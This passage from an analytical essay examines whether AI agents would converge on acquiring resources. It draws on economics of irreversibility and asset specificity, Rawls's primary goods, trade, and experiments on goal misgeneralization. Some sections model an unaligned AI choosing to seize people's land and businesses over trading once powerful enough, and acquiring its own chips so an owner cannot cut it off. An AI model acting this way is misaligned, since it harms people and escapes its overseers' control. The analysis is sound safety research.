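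Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the analysis to agents that sometimes prefer commitment, meaning a smaller menu. For example, someone who expects to be tempted may leave their credit card at home. Dekel et al. also cite a later interpretation by Kreps in which the model is about unforeseen contingencies, so the agent need not be able to list everything that might happen. A person may keep savings for emergencies without having a particular one in mind.

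Gallow gives two more reasons to prefer a smaller menu. A longer one takes more effort to choose from, and having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition.

### Waiting before buying something specialised

Machinery often sells for much less than it cost. Arrow points out that the owner cannot recover the installation cost, may have to pay for removal, and may find that specialised equipment has little value to anyone else. For simplicity, he assumes that resale is impossible. A firm may then refuse an investment that looks profitable on current calculations, because it expects to want to sell before long.

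Suppose a firm buys a machine for $100 that earns $30 this year and nothing after that. Ignoring interest, the firm makes $10 if it can resell the machine for $80 at the end of the year, and loses $70 if it can't resell it.

Unlike Arrow's firm, which knows the future, the buyer in Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) does not, but can wait to find out. In the paper's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

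If the firm builds now, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, for a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has an even chance of spending $800 next year for an income of $150 a year. In today's money, that income is worth $1,500 and the factory costs about $727, so the expected profit from waiting is half of $773, or about $386. The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable, and being able to wait is worth about $86 to it.

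Waiting pays because the firm avoids owning a widget factory when widgets are cheap. If the factory cost less than about $642, the income lost by waiting would outweigh that benefit, and the firm should build at once.

Suppose instead that the firm could sell the factory next year for the full $800 if the price fell. Building now would then be worth about $414, more than waiting is worth. If the resale price were below $740, however, the firm in this example would put off the purchase, so a loss on resale of more than $60, or 7.5 per cent, is enough to change its decision.

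Pindyck says that investments are usually irreversible because the equipment is specific to one industry or firm. A steel plant can only make steel, so when demand for steel falls, other steel companies will not pay much for the plant. But he notes that office equipment, vehicles and computers also resell for well below their purchase price, even when new. A computer can therefore be convertible in the sense that its owner can put it to many uses, even though the owner may take a heavy loss in exchanging it for something else.

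Irreversibility can also reduce how much an agent buys. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* models a firm that chooses its capacity while future demand is uncertain. In the model, moderate uncertainty makes the best capacity much smaller than it would be if the firm could undo its investments.

Waiting can also mean losing an opportunity. Pindyck gives the examples of a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm, and a patent or mineral lease about to expire. An agent in a race with others may therefore have to buy specialised resources before it knows whether it will need them.

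An agent that puts off building may still have reason to acquire other things. In Pindyck's example, the opportunity to build the factory is worth $386 today. If that opportunity depended on owning a patent or a particular plot of land, a firm that doesn't plan to build this year should still be willing to pay up to $386 for the patent or land. The firm also has a reason to keep its $800 in a form it can spend on something else if the price of widgets falls.

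## Are there goals that more resources do not serve?

The argument for convergent acquisition assumes that having a resource never sets a goal back. The treasure set the hermit's goal back indirectly, by attracting visitors. Having a resource can also set a goal back directly, if the goal is to limit what the agent has.

### Three kinds of goal

Any given resource helps with some goals, makes no difference to others, and hinders still others. An agent that wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible can always use more computing power. In Sharadin's examples, a million dollars is no better than one for someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, and wealth hinders someone who wants to belong to the middle class.

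Whether more of a resource serves a goal depends on how much the person already has, as well as on what the resource is. Someone who wants only a dollar's worth of gum has no use for a second dollar. A penniless person who wants to be middle-class needs a good deal of money, but beyond some point, more money would take them out of the middle class.

Suppose an agent wants a certain valley to stay untouched. Cutting down the valley's trees would work against this goal, but resources from elsewhere could pay for fences and guards. Outside the valley, the agent could be as acquisitive as one that wants to make paperclips. The goal of living simply is more restrictive, at least if it means owning little. If it only means using little, an unspent fortune in the bank is compatible with it.

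Sharadin calls the gum goal "easy" and the middle-class goal "humble", and notes that Bostrom's examples are mostly "open-ended" goals like calculating pi, which seem able to use any amount of resources. A conclusion about superintelligent agents in general would need a reason to think most of them have open-ended goals, and Sharadin finds no such reason in Bostrom.

This is a fair criticism, but the share of goals that are open-ended is different from the share of agents with at least one open-ended goal. The person buying gum presumably wants other things too. If an agent has ten goals, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being open-ended, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them is. If each goal also has a 10 per cent chance of being harmed by the resource (and no goal is of both kinds), about 41 per cent of agents have at least one goal of each kind and must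 weigh one against the other.

### Rawls on what everyone wants

Political philosophers argued about a similar claim about human goals long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". These people, whom Rawls calls the parties, do not know their social position, their talents or what they want from life. Without knowing what they want, they seem to have no way of telling which principles would suit them.

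Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own goals can still ask for primary goods, which a rational person wants whatever else they want. His list includes rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. He thought people with more of these can generally expect more success in whatever they set out to do.

Sharadin counts this among several earlier uses of convergence in philosophy. Another is Kant's argument that people have reason to want a world in which they help one another, because they are limited and sometimes need help whatever their goals are. These arguments reach welcome conclusions, whereas Bostrom uses the same form of reasoning to reach an alarming one.

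Schwartz objected in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) that a society built on a preference for more wealth over less would be unacceptable to someone who turned out to be a socialist. Thomas Nagel argued that primary goods favour individualistic ways of life over those that depend on particular relationships between people. Rodewald's *Does Liberalism Rest on a Mistake?* (1985) summarises these criticisms as the claim that some conceptions of the good life do not need all the primary goods, and that the goods are more useful for some conceptions than for others.

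A different objection concerns people who already have enough. *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a critique of Rawls, compares a life plan to climbing a mountain called Piz Palü. If the plan can only succeed or fail, primary goods are like climbing boots. They are worth having only as tools, so a climber with one good pair has little reason to want forty.

Rawls had already acknowledged that some people might not want more primary goods, for religious or other reasons. But he argued that nobody would force them to accept more and that nobody suffers from having greater liberty, so it was rational for the parties to ask for a larger share in case they turned out to want it.

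This works well if people can avoid the effects of the goods by refusing them. But suppose a village opens a quarry that pays each resident $5,000 a year. A resident who values silence will still hear the quarry after returning the money. Another, who wants to live among people who care little for money, cannot make the neighbours refuse their shares. Schwartz's socialist has the same difficulty, because he objects to the kind of society and not only to the size of his own income.

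According to Rodewald, Rawls added in 1975 that the imagined parties have to reason as if they preferred more primary goods, but real people need not have that preference. Rawls also thought his critics had not shown that just institutions would in practice unfairly exclude any way of life. Rodewald agrees, but considers it false that all rational people want more primary goods. If the preference for more is only a device for choosing principles of justice, it cannot help predict what a real agent will pursue.

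Rawls later moved further from the original claim. In a preface written in 1990, he called his first account of primary goods a serious weakness because it left unclear whether something is a primary good purely because of human psychology or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He chose the moral ideal and defined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life, as distinct from what they prefer or desire. This may be a better foundation for a theory of justice, but it doesn't support a claim about what agents with unknown goals will want.

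### The same goods in different hands

Amartya Sen (1980) argued in *Equality of What?* that even people who want the same things differ in how well they can turn goods into what they value. Someone with a physical disability may need far more money than other people to move about, but the disability doesn't change that person's share under Rawls's principle for distributing primary goods. Sen thought such differences were widespread, since needs also vary with health, climate, location, working conditions and body size.

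Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's approach because it located advantage in goods themselves rather than in a relationship between goods and people. He proposed comparing "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs and take part in the life of the community.

Suppose two people each have $60 a month and want to visit a friend as often as possible. One takes the bus for $3 a visit and can go 20 times. The other uses a wheelchair and, because the buses have no ramps, has to take an adapted taxi that costs $30 a visit, so this person can go only twice. Another $30 would buy the first person ten more visits but the second person only one. If the bus company then fits ramps, the second person can also go 20 times on the original $60, with no change in the person or the goal.

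How convertible a resource is therefore depends on who holds it and where, as well as on what they want. Sen remarked that this would matter much less if human beings were very similar to each other. Humans are very similar compared with the full range of possible agents. Nearly every human project requires the person pursuing it to eat, so food is close to a general-purpose resource for people, but a computer program has no direct use for it. Some items on people's lists of things useful for any goal may be there because of the needs of the human body.

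### What carries over to an agent with unknown goals

The criticisms of Rawls readily apply to an agent whose goals might be anything. Such an agent could have a life plan centered on a single mountain, or one that wealth would spoil, and its ability to use a given resource could differ from a human's far more than one person's differs from another's. The support for Rawls's list applies less well to such an agent, because much of it comes from human psychology and institutions. A right to vote or a sense of one's own worth means little outside a society, and income is useful only where other people accept payment.

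Rawls's parties also differ from Bostrom's agents in that they do not know their own ends. An agent calculating pi knows what it wants, and only the people trying to predict its behaviour do not. Suppose a resource is worth 10 to one person in ten and nothing to anyone else. Behind the veil of ignorance, each person has a one in ten chance of being the one who can use it, so it is worth 1 to each of them on average, and all ten would give up a little to get it. Once they learn their ends, nine would give up nothing for it. An observer's ignorance of an agent's ends does not give the agent this reason to acquire the resource.

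An AI system waiting for its next instructions is more like one of Rawls's parties. It doesn't yet know what its task will be, so it has the kind of reason for flexibility that Kreps described.

Rawls also assumed that people can adjust their ends to their situation. Someone who inherits a boat may take up sailing, and a person who becomes rich often finds new things to want. This makes resources more useful to people than their original goals would suggest. An agent with a fixed final goal would not come to want sailing for its own sake, so it would value a boat only for what it contributed to that goal.

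### When an agent can ignore or give away what it has

In economics, "free disposal" is the assumption that an agent can get rid of anything it does not want at no cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model comes close to this, because the agent can leave any item unused forever without consequences. Outside the model, whether an agent can do so depends on the goal, the resource and other agents.

An agent that wants to own nothing at the end of the year can accept a tonne of gold in March and still meet its goal by giving the gold away in November. If it wants never to own anything, it fails when it accepts the gold, and giving it away later doesn't help. Similarly, an agent that cuts down a forest it wanted to preserve cannot undo the damage by returning the timber.

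Keeping something unused can also be expensive. Gold needs guarding, land may be taxed, and a stock of chemicals can leak. Giving a resource away requires a recipient, and the giver may object to what the recipient would do with it. A pacifist who inherits an arsenal can't leave it unguarded or hand it to whoever asks, and may have to pay to have it destroyed. An agent with surplus computing power has a similar problem if the only takers are rivals who would use it against the agent's goal.

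These difficulties are smallest for resources like money in a stable society, which are easy to keep and which many people will gladly take. Even then, Rawls's reply has a limit, because his parties are dividing goods that their society will produce anyway. An agent that has to mine, build or fight for its resources would save effort by not acquiring the ones it intends to give away.

### What it takes to promote a goal

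Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal involves. On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This account must specify what the action's effect is compared with, and Sharadin argues that the usual answers all fail.

One way to tell whether an action serves a goal is to check whether it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin imagines Artie, a job applicant who will be hired only if he does nothing. Doing nothing clearly gets him the job, but it fails this test because it can't raise his chances above what they would be if he did nothing.

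Another test is to compare the action with what would happen if the agent didn't do it. Suppose writing to either the head of department or the dean would get Artie the job, and he would write to one if he didn't write to the other. Writing to the head of department then makes no difference to his chances, so by this test it doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees that he gets the job.

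A third answer is to compare the goal's probability just before and just after the action. Artie now has the job and wants tenure (a permanent post). He has a 95 per cent chance if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes occasionally and almost none if he never publishes. He is very likely to publish regularly, so his chance before he decides is about 91 per cent. If he decides to publish occasionally, his chance falls to 75 per cent, so by this measure the decision is a setback, even though publishing occasionally is far better than not publishing.

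Sharadin solves this by defining promotion as a comparison between two specified actions. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B. For example, publishing occasionally promotes the goal of getting tenure when compared with never publishing, but not when compared with publishing regularly.

Bostrom's premise, then, also depends on what acquiring resources is compared with. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none probably promotes almost any goal, but Sharadin thinks this is alarming only if agents often face that choice. He gives the analogy of a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he will do better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but nobody needs to avoid him unless those are his only options. Sharadin suggests that people could prevent the all-or-nothing choice by guaranteeing every agent a basic income.

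Sharadin rejects the premise that would be alarming, which is that extreme resources serve an agent's goals better than moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy gum is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Even for open-ended goals, trying to acquire extreme resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones, and can fail more disastrously.

Sharadin is right that "more resources help" is incomplete unless it specifies the alternative they help more than. But this contrastive account doesn't rule out Bostrom's conclusion. If seizing extreme resources gives an agent a better chance of achieving its goal than any other available action, then it promotes that goal compared with every alternative, including moderate ones. Whether that is true for most goals depends on what the resources can do and how hard they are to get. A basic income would be enough for an agent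 that wants to buy gum, but not for one that wants ever more decimals of pi.

Sharadin also considers a "fit-based" account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the world the goal describes. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand, each grain it counts promotes that goal. Owning a great deal of energy does not, unless the goal requires that much. On this account, acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes few goals.

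This result depends on excluding means that are helpful but not necessary. A faster counting machine would make a complete count more likely, but acquiring it would not itself bring the count any closer to complete. In an earlier paper, Sharadin combined the fit-based account with a probabilistic one, so that an action can promote a goal in either way. Sharadin acknowledges that combining them here brings back the question of what to compare the action with.

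### A resource that the agent never uses

The accounts disagree about a resource that an agent could use but never will. Suppose an agent wants to reach an island by evening and plans to walk across a bridge. Someone unexpectedly offers it a free boat. If the bridge were closed, the agent would have an 80 per cent chance of getting there with the boat and no chance without it.

In one version, the agent knows that the bridge is open. In the other, there is a 5 per cent chance that the bridge is closed, and the agent's chance of success is 95 per cent without the boat and 99 per cent with it. The bridge turns out to be open, so the boat stays in its shed.

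| What taking the boat is compared with | Bridge known to be open | Bridge might be closed |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing at all, not even crossing the bridge | promotes the goal | promotes the goal |
| Not taking the boat | does not | promotes the goal |
| The chance of success just before the offer | does not | promotes the goal |
| Leaving the boat and crossing as planned (contrastive account) | does not | promotes the goal |
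| How closely the world already fits the goal (fit-based account) | does not | does not |

The first row is clearly wrong about the open bridge, because it attributes to the boat a success that comes entirely from walking. On the other accounts, a resource does not promote a goal if the agent knows it will never need the resource, however many uses the resource has. Sharadin's closest example is a gum buyer who has a million dollars and is offered one more dollar. The extra dollar is as convertible as the rest, but it does nothing for the goal of buying gum.

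If the bridge might be closed, the boat is worth taking even if the agent never launches it, just as the taxi money is worth having in Levinstein and Rushing's example of the bus to the airport. The fit-based account alone does not explain this, because an unused boat does not bring the agent closer to the island.

An unused resource can also help by changing what others do. If a ferryman charges $20 to people without a boat and $5 to those who could row themselves, owning a boat saves $15 on every crossing, even if the owner never uses it.

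## Can technology and trade make specialised resources convertible?

Someone who owns a boat and never wants to row it can still sell it or break it up for timber. Many specialised resources can be traded or converted in this way, which gives defenders of convergent acquisition a good reply. A capable agent doesn't need resources that already serve its goal if it can use technology to convert what it finds, or trade it for something that does. How far the reply succeeds depends on how many resources conversion uses up and whether anyone is willing to trade.

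### Technology as a resource

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent's resources can include technology that makes conversions possible. Suppose an agent wants copper wire and has ten lumps of ore. The ore is useless without a furnace, but if the agent has one, it can assign the furnace and a lump of ore to the same region, smelt the ore, and get back the furnace and a bar of copper.

In the model, an item can serve only one region at a time. This is realistic for a furnace but not for knowledge of how to smelt, which a thousand workshops can use at once. Once a capable agent has the knowledge needed for conversion, it may therefore be able to spread it very easily, but it would still have to build every furnace.

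Technology can give agents with unrelated goals a reason to acquire the same raw materials, even if the machines that process them, such as furnaces, are specialised. Suppose 100 agents each need a different machine to turn rock into something they want. Few of them will want each other's machines, but all 100 will want rock, and that can be enough to defend the claim that resource acquisition is convergent.

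Bostrom had something like this in mind when he said that mature technology could make basic matter and energy usable for almost any purpose. Omohundro likewise expects autonomous systems to use every atom and every joule to increase expected utility. Under his "resource balance principle", a system should divide its resources so that a little more given to any part would add the same expected utility. If another kilowatt would win the chess robot three more games a day in its search program but only one more in its opening library, the robot should move electricity from the library to the search program until an extra kilowatt would win as many games in either.

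The principle applies directly to electricity because both programs can use it. If the robot instead has spare storage, and exchanging it for electricity loses half the storage's value, the robot should make the exchange only while electricity is worth more than twice as much to it as storage. With a loss of 90 per cent, electricity would have to be worth more than ten times as much. Efficient agents can therefore end up with large surpluses of resources they would rather have in another form.

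### What conversion takes

Physics limits what technology can convert. Chemistry can rearrange atoms but cannot turn one element into another, and making copper in nuclear reactions would take enormous amounts of energy, so in practice an agent that wants copper needs materials that already contain it.

Nearly all rock contains a little copper. Suppose good ore is 1 per cent copper and ordinary rock is 0.005 per cent. An agent with the right technology could use either, but it would have to process 200 times as much ordinary rock for each tonne of copper. It would use the good ore first, and turn to ordinary rock only if the ore ran out or was hard to take from its owner. Better technology makes more things worth taking eventually, but an agent with a modest goal may achieve it before it gets to most of them.

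Equipment adds a fixed cost. Suppose a plant that recovers copper from scrap costs the equivalent of 200 tonnes of copper and recovers 5 tonnes from every 100 tonnes of scrap. An agent with 3,000 tonnes of scrap would get only 150 tonnes of copper, so it should leave the scrap alone. With 10,000 tonnes it would get 500, for a net gain of 300. Once the plant exists, each extra tonne of scrap is worth having if collecting and processing it costs less than 50 kilograms of copper.

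This makes the technological reply strongest for agents with open-ended goals. An agent that wants as much copper as possible has a reason to build the plant and then look for more scrap, while one that wants a single coil of wire has no reason to do either. An agent with a deadline is also limited to resources it can convert in time.

### Selling what one cannot use

An agent with ore doesn't need a furnace if it can trade the ore to someone who has one. But specialised resources usually sell at a loss, and economists have studied these losses closely.

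In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson (2009) describes specific assets as those that lose productive value when redeployed to other uses or users. Snyder (2024), in *Asset Specificity*, measures specificity by how much value an asset loses when it moves to its next best use. A machine worth $100 in its current use and $30 in its next best use would lose 70 per cent of its value if moved. Snyder's own example is a plug that fits an iPhone but not an Android phone.

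In *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*, Peter Klein (2007) distinguishes Williamson's concept from "plasticity", a term the economists Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward introduced for the range of uses an asset has. A hotel that could become a hostel for almost the same profit, but nothing else, has low plasticity and low specificity. An old ocean liner that could become a restaurant, a museum or scrap metal has higher plasticity, but its owner may lose most of its value in every case. To be convertible in the sense the argument needs, a resource must have both high plasticity and low specificity.

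Besides physical design, Williamson lists location, skills learned on the job, brand names, and capacity built for one customer as sources of asset specificity. Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, gives the example of Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors in 1919. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched to supplying other carmakers immediately and without cost. Williamson points out that a market that starts with many bidders can shrink in this way to a few parties who depend on each other.

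### What aerospace equipment sold for

The best direct evidence on these losses comes from the American aerospace industry after the Cold War, when it had far more equipment than it needed. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) studied three large plants in southern California that wound down in this period. They obtained records of more than 20,000 lots, from forklifts to cafeteria chairs, which sold for $18.7 million in total.

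For 127 of the more valuable pieces, they could compare the sale price with what the equipment had originally cost, allowing for inflation and age. These are the discounts that remained:

| Type of equipment | Discount on replacement cost |
|---|---|
| Forklifts and similar | 42% |
| Machine tools | 63% |
| Instruments | 63% |
| Miscellaneous | 69% |
| Profilers | 84% |

Profilers are cutting machines, at least 75 feet long, that shape large sections of wing or fuselage, and few other industries need anything like them. Ramey and Shapiro mention a newspaper report of one that cost $5 million new and sold for $2,500 at auction. Some of the categories are small (six lots of forklifts and seven of profilers), so the exact figures are uncertain, but their order is as expected. Across the whole sample, equipment was worth an estimated 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

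A specialised resource can lose much of its value when it is converted to a new use. One wind tunnel, which could produce winds of up to 270 miles an hour, was bought by a company outside its original industry to rent to customers such as architects and designers of bicycle helmets. Most of them needed only low speeds, so the tunnel's high-speed capability, which had been expensive to build, was worth nothing to them.

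Patient sellers lost less, because other aerospace firms paid more than outsiders but were harder to find. The first plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months selling privately before holding an auction. Aerospace firms accounted for 32 per cent of its sales by value. The second plant's owner was heavily in debt and sold everything at auction, and aerospace firms accounted for 4.6 per cent. Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference to how impatient the owners were, since the plants seem to have had similar equipment. Resources are therefore more convertible for an agent that can wait.

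Newer data suggest that aerospace is not an extreme case. Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* collects estimates from bankruptcy filings between 2000 and 2018 of what American firms' assets would fetch in liquidation. Property, plant and equipment would fetch 35 per cent of their book value after depreciation in the average industry, over 60 per cent in transportation services and under 10 per cent in personal services. Estimates for inventories ranged from almost 90 per cent for car dealers to less than 20 per cent for restaurants.

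Kermani and Ma trace much of the variation between industries in how much of their value assets recover to three physical attributes: how costly the assets are to move, how much design work went into them, and how quickly they wear out. By their estimates, equipment with no transport cost, no customisation and no depreciation would recover about 100 per cent of its value. An agent that plans ahead can consider these attributes when choosing equipment. Williamson notes that a designer can make a product less specific by giving up some performance, and people at one car factory told Ramey and Shapiro that it paid 10 or 15 per cent extra for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure.

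Suppose making a $100 machine reconfigurable adds $15 to its cost, and reconfiguring it would avoid a $63 loss on resale. The extra $15 is worth paying if the chance of needing to reconfigure it is above about 24 per cent.

### How much convergence trade restores

An agent that gets aerospace equipment for nothing and sells it at 28 cents on the dollar gains money, whether it wants to make paperclips or calculate decimals of pi. If it bought the same equipment new to resell, it would lose 72 cents on the dollar. Trade therefore gives agents with unrelated goals a reason to acquire specialised resources that they can get very cheaply, including by theft.

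An agent's reason to acquire things to sell also weakens as it acquires more of them. Suppose a specialised part sells for $99 if the agent offers one, and the price of every part falls by $1 for each extra part on offer. Selling 50 parts brings in $2,500, but selling 80 brings in only $1,600, so the agent has no reason to acquire more than 50. A paperclip maker could use any amount of steel, but its income from selling something it can't use depends on how much of it other people want.

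Money depends even more on other people. A billion dollars would be useless to the last agent on Earth, even if the mines, factories and power stations still worked. An agent that holds its wealth as money therefore has a reason to preserve its trading partners and the institutions that make them accept money.

### Trading and taking

Some writers have hoped that the gains from trade would make powerful AI systems behave well. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Hall (2007) argued that such systems would act ethically to gain from trade and comparative advantage, and Waser (2008) argued that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

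Suppose an AI system wants as many machines as possible, each made from one chip and one frame. In an hour, it can make 10 chips or 10 frames, while a group of people can make 1 chip or 5 frames. Working alone for 100 hours, the AI system can make 500 machines. If it instead makes 650 chips and 350 frames, then trades 100 chips for 200 of the people's frames, it can make 550 machines. The people also gain, because making the 200 frames takes them 40 hours, while making 100 chips would have taken all 100.

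This shows that trading is better than ignoring people, but not that it is better than taking what they have. Suppose the people's land and materials would let the AI system make another 300 machines every 100 hours. Taking them would raise its output to 800, minus any output lost because of the conflict. Over the first 100 hours alone, trade is better if the conflict would reduce output by more than 250 machines.

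Trade looks worse to an agent that plans over many periods. Taking gains the agent 250 more machines than trading in every period, so if the conflict happens only once and the agent loses 1,000 machines in it, the agent makes up that loss after four periods. People could keep a patient agent trading only if they could keep inflicting losses on it, or were so likely to win that it would not risk a conflict.

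Benson-Tilsen and Soares give this reply in general terms. Their agents trade and cooperate only while this brings in more than force or other means would. They think Waser's intuition is reasonable if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage could rearrange the places where people live however it liked, and would do so if that yielded far more than trade and its goals gave it no reason not to.

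Specialised resources slow this down, because assets are often worth much less without the people who work with them. Kermani and Ma found that the median firm in their sample of bankrupt firms was worth about twice as much in operation as in liquidation. An agent that seized a factory but lost its workers, suppliers and customers might be left with something closer to the liquidation value.

It could try to seize the whole business and leave it running, but the business would work less well after the takeover. In theory, seizing the business can never be worse than trading with it, since the new owner could let it operate exactly as before and intervene only when that would help. Williamson considers the same argument in explaining why one giant firm doesn't own everything, and finds that it fails in practice because it relies on promises nobody can fully enforce. The owner would have to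 promise not to interfere without good reason or shift profits in the accounts, and the managers would have to promise to look after equipment that was no longer theirs.

The protection lasts only while the agent needs people whose interests differ from its own. An AI system that could replace the workforce with machines, or with copies of itself that shared its goal, would have much less trouble running what it took. Until then, its need for specialised human skills gives it a real reason to keep trading. But this only requires it to preserve the people whose work it needs, and there may not be many of them.

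### The strategy-stealing assumption

If technology and trade made everything convertible, agents with different values would compete for the same things in much the same ways. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a similar assumption, that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that does not share people's goals) could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much "flexible influence". They could later use this influence for whatever they decide they want.

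The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, an extra move can never hurt, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win. The proof depends on the extra move being harmless, much as the argument for convergent acquisition depends on extra resources being harmless.

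Christiano uses this as an assumption in further arguments, for example that a particular way of aligning AI would turn out acceptably. If the assumption holds, people who start with most of the world's resources and have AI systems that will compete on their behalf can expect to keep most of the influence over the future, without first working out what they ultimately want.

The assumption holds only if influence can be converted into what people value, as well as into what the AI values. Suppose an AI that wants aluminium sculptures buys up farmland and covers it with smelters. People could copy this strategy and own just as many smelters, but they would go hungry unless someone else still grew food. They would have as much aluminium as the AI but be less able to get what they want. Wei Dai, in a comment on the post, makes a related distinction between gaining as much flexible influence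 as the AI and reaching a good outcome, which may, for example, depend on acting quickly.

The strategy also fails if people can't build AI systems that will carry it out for them. Christiano adds that even if researchers learn how to align AI, people may not use the methods. He is particularly worried that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This would advance the AI's values more than if they had dropped out of the competition.

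Another weakness is that people care about the present. Suppose they have 90 per cent of all resources and an AI has 10 per cent. If people use half of theirs for current needs while the AI devotes everything to the future, people's share of the resources devoted to the future falls to 45 out of 55, or 82 per cent. Christiano accepts that this gives unaligned AI an advantage, but thinks it is a one-time effect that doesn't change the basic dynamics.

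Wei Dai isn't sure that the loss would happen only once. If people spent so much that their resources grew by only 2 per cent a year while the AI's grew by 5 per cent, people's share of all resources would fall from 90 to about 33 per cent in a century. Wei Dai thinks even a one-time loss could be serious if people would, on reflection, have wanted to give the future more weight.

Wei Dai also doubts that people could steal a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano replies that they would not have to understand it, because the AI working for them would draw on everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful. This answers the objection if people can trust that AI's judgement, but whether they can is largely the problem the assumption was meant to set aside.

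### Computing power

Computing power is one of the first things Omohundro's chess robot would seek, and it may be the best candidate for a resource that technology has made convertible. An ordinary processor can run any program, given enough time and memory. Switching it from calculating pi to searching chess positions takes only a change of software, whereas a forklift can't be repurposed this way.

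Some chips are less versatile. Graphics processors carry out many similar calculations at once, which suits them to producing images, simulating physical systems and training neural networks, but not to work in which each step has to wait for the one before. The chips people use to mine Bitcoin compute one mathematical function and can do almost nothing else.

Specialised chips exist because they are faster or use less energy at their job. Suppose one does its job 50 times as fast as a general-purpose chip but can't do any other. As with the choice between a laboratory and money, the more versatile option is better only if the agent has enough equally likely needs, which here means more than 50 possible jobs. So even uncertain agents may not all converge on the most convertible hardware.

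Computing also has to be combined with other resources. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) count time, energy, entropy and free energy among the physical resources that computational work requires. Chips are useless without electricity, for example. A computer also produces only information, which is all that an agent calculating pi needs, but an agent that wants paperclips also needs steel and machines to bend it.

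Chips do well on two of the three attributes that Kermani and Ma identify, since they are easy to transport and general-purpose ones need no customising for each buyer. They do badly on the third, durability. Ramey and Shapiro cite older estimates that industrial machinery depreciates by 12 per cent a year and computers by up to 30 per cent. After three years, the machinery would keep 68 per cent of its original value, and a computer depreciating at 30 per cent a year would keep 34 per cent. An agent that wants a lasting store of value should therefore prefer something else, even if it expects to need a lot of computing later.

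An agent can avoid bearing this loss itself by renting computing power. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 to buy and $2 an hour to rent. Leaving aside electricity and resale, an agent that needs the chip for less than 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous use, spends less by renting. If the agent could resell the chip for 35 per cent of its purchase price, the break-even point would fall to 6,500 hours, or about nine months.

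Where such a market exists, an agent with a short task has good reason to want computing time but little reason to own a data centre. Its access depends on money and the owner's consent. If it expects the owner to refuse, or to cut it off partway through, it has a reason to acquire its own chips, even if it will need them for only a week.

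## What do experiments with AI agents show?

An AI agent may keep gathering a resource that has only one use, even when there is nothing left to use it on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. They rewarded it only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

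In a maze with six keys and three chests, the trained agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only three and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They suggest that collecting keys was the easier goal to learn because it gave the agent more frequent signs of progress and went along with success in training. A similar environment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why training did not correct the mistake. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost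 like one that wants only chests, but the difference becomes obvious with 10 keys and 3 chests.

A key that only opens chests is a very specialised resource, so convertibility cannot explain why this agent hoarded keys. Thorstad doubts that more capable systems will make the same mistake. He notes that the agent was very simple and that a current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be an error. When he suggested hoarding keys to GPT-4o, its response rejected the idea as inefficient.

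### Three reasons to gather

We can't tell why an agent gathers something just by watching it do so, as the keys example shows. The resource may serve the agent's goal, as the argument for convergent acquisition assumes. Training may have made gathering an end in itself, as it seems to have done with the keys. Or the agent may be imitating people. This is a serious possibility for language models because they learn from human writing, which often describes people hoarding and competing for things.

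Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the setting:

| Why the agent gathers | If the resource loses its use | If only the wording of the scene changes |
|---|---|---|
| It serves the goal | Gathering stops | No change |
| It is an end in itself | Gathering continues | No change |
| The agent imitates people | Depends on what people would do in such a scene | Gathering may change a lot |

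More than one explanation can be true of the same agent, but convertibility matters directly only when the agent gathers a resource because the resource helps it achieve a goal.

### Energy in a simulated world

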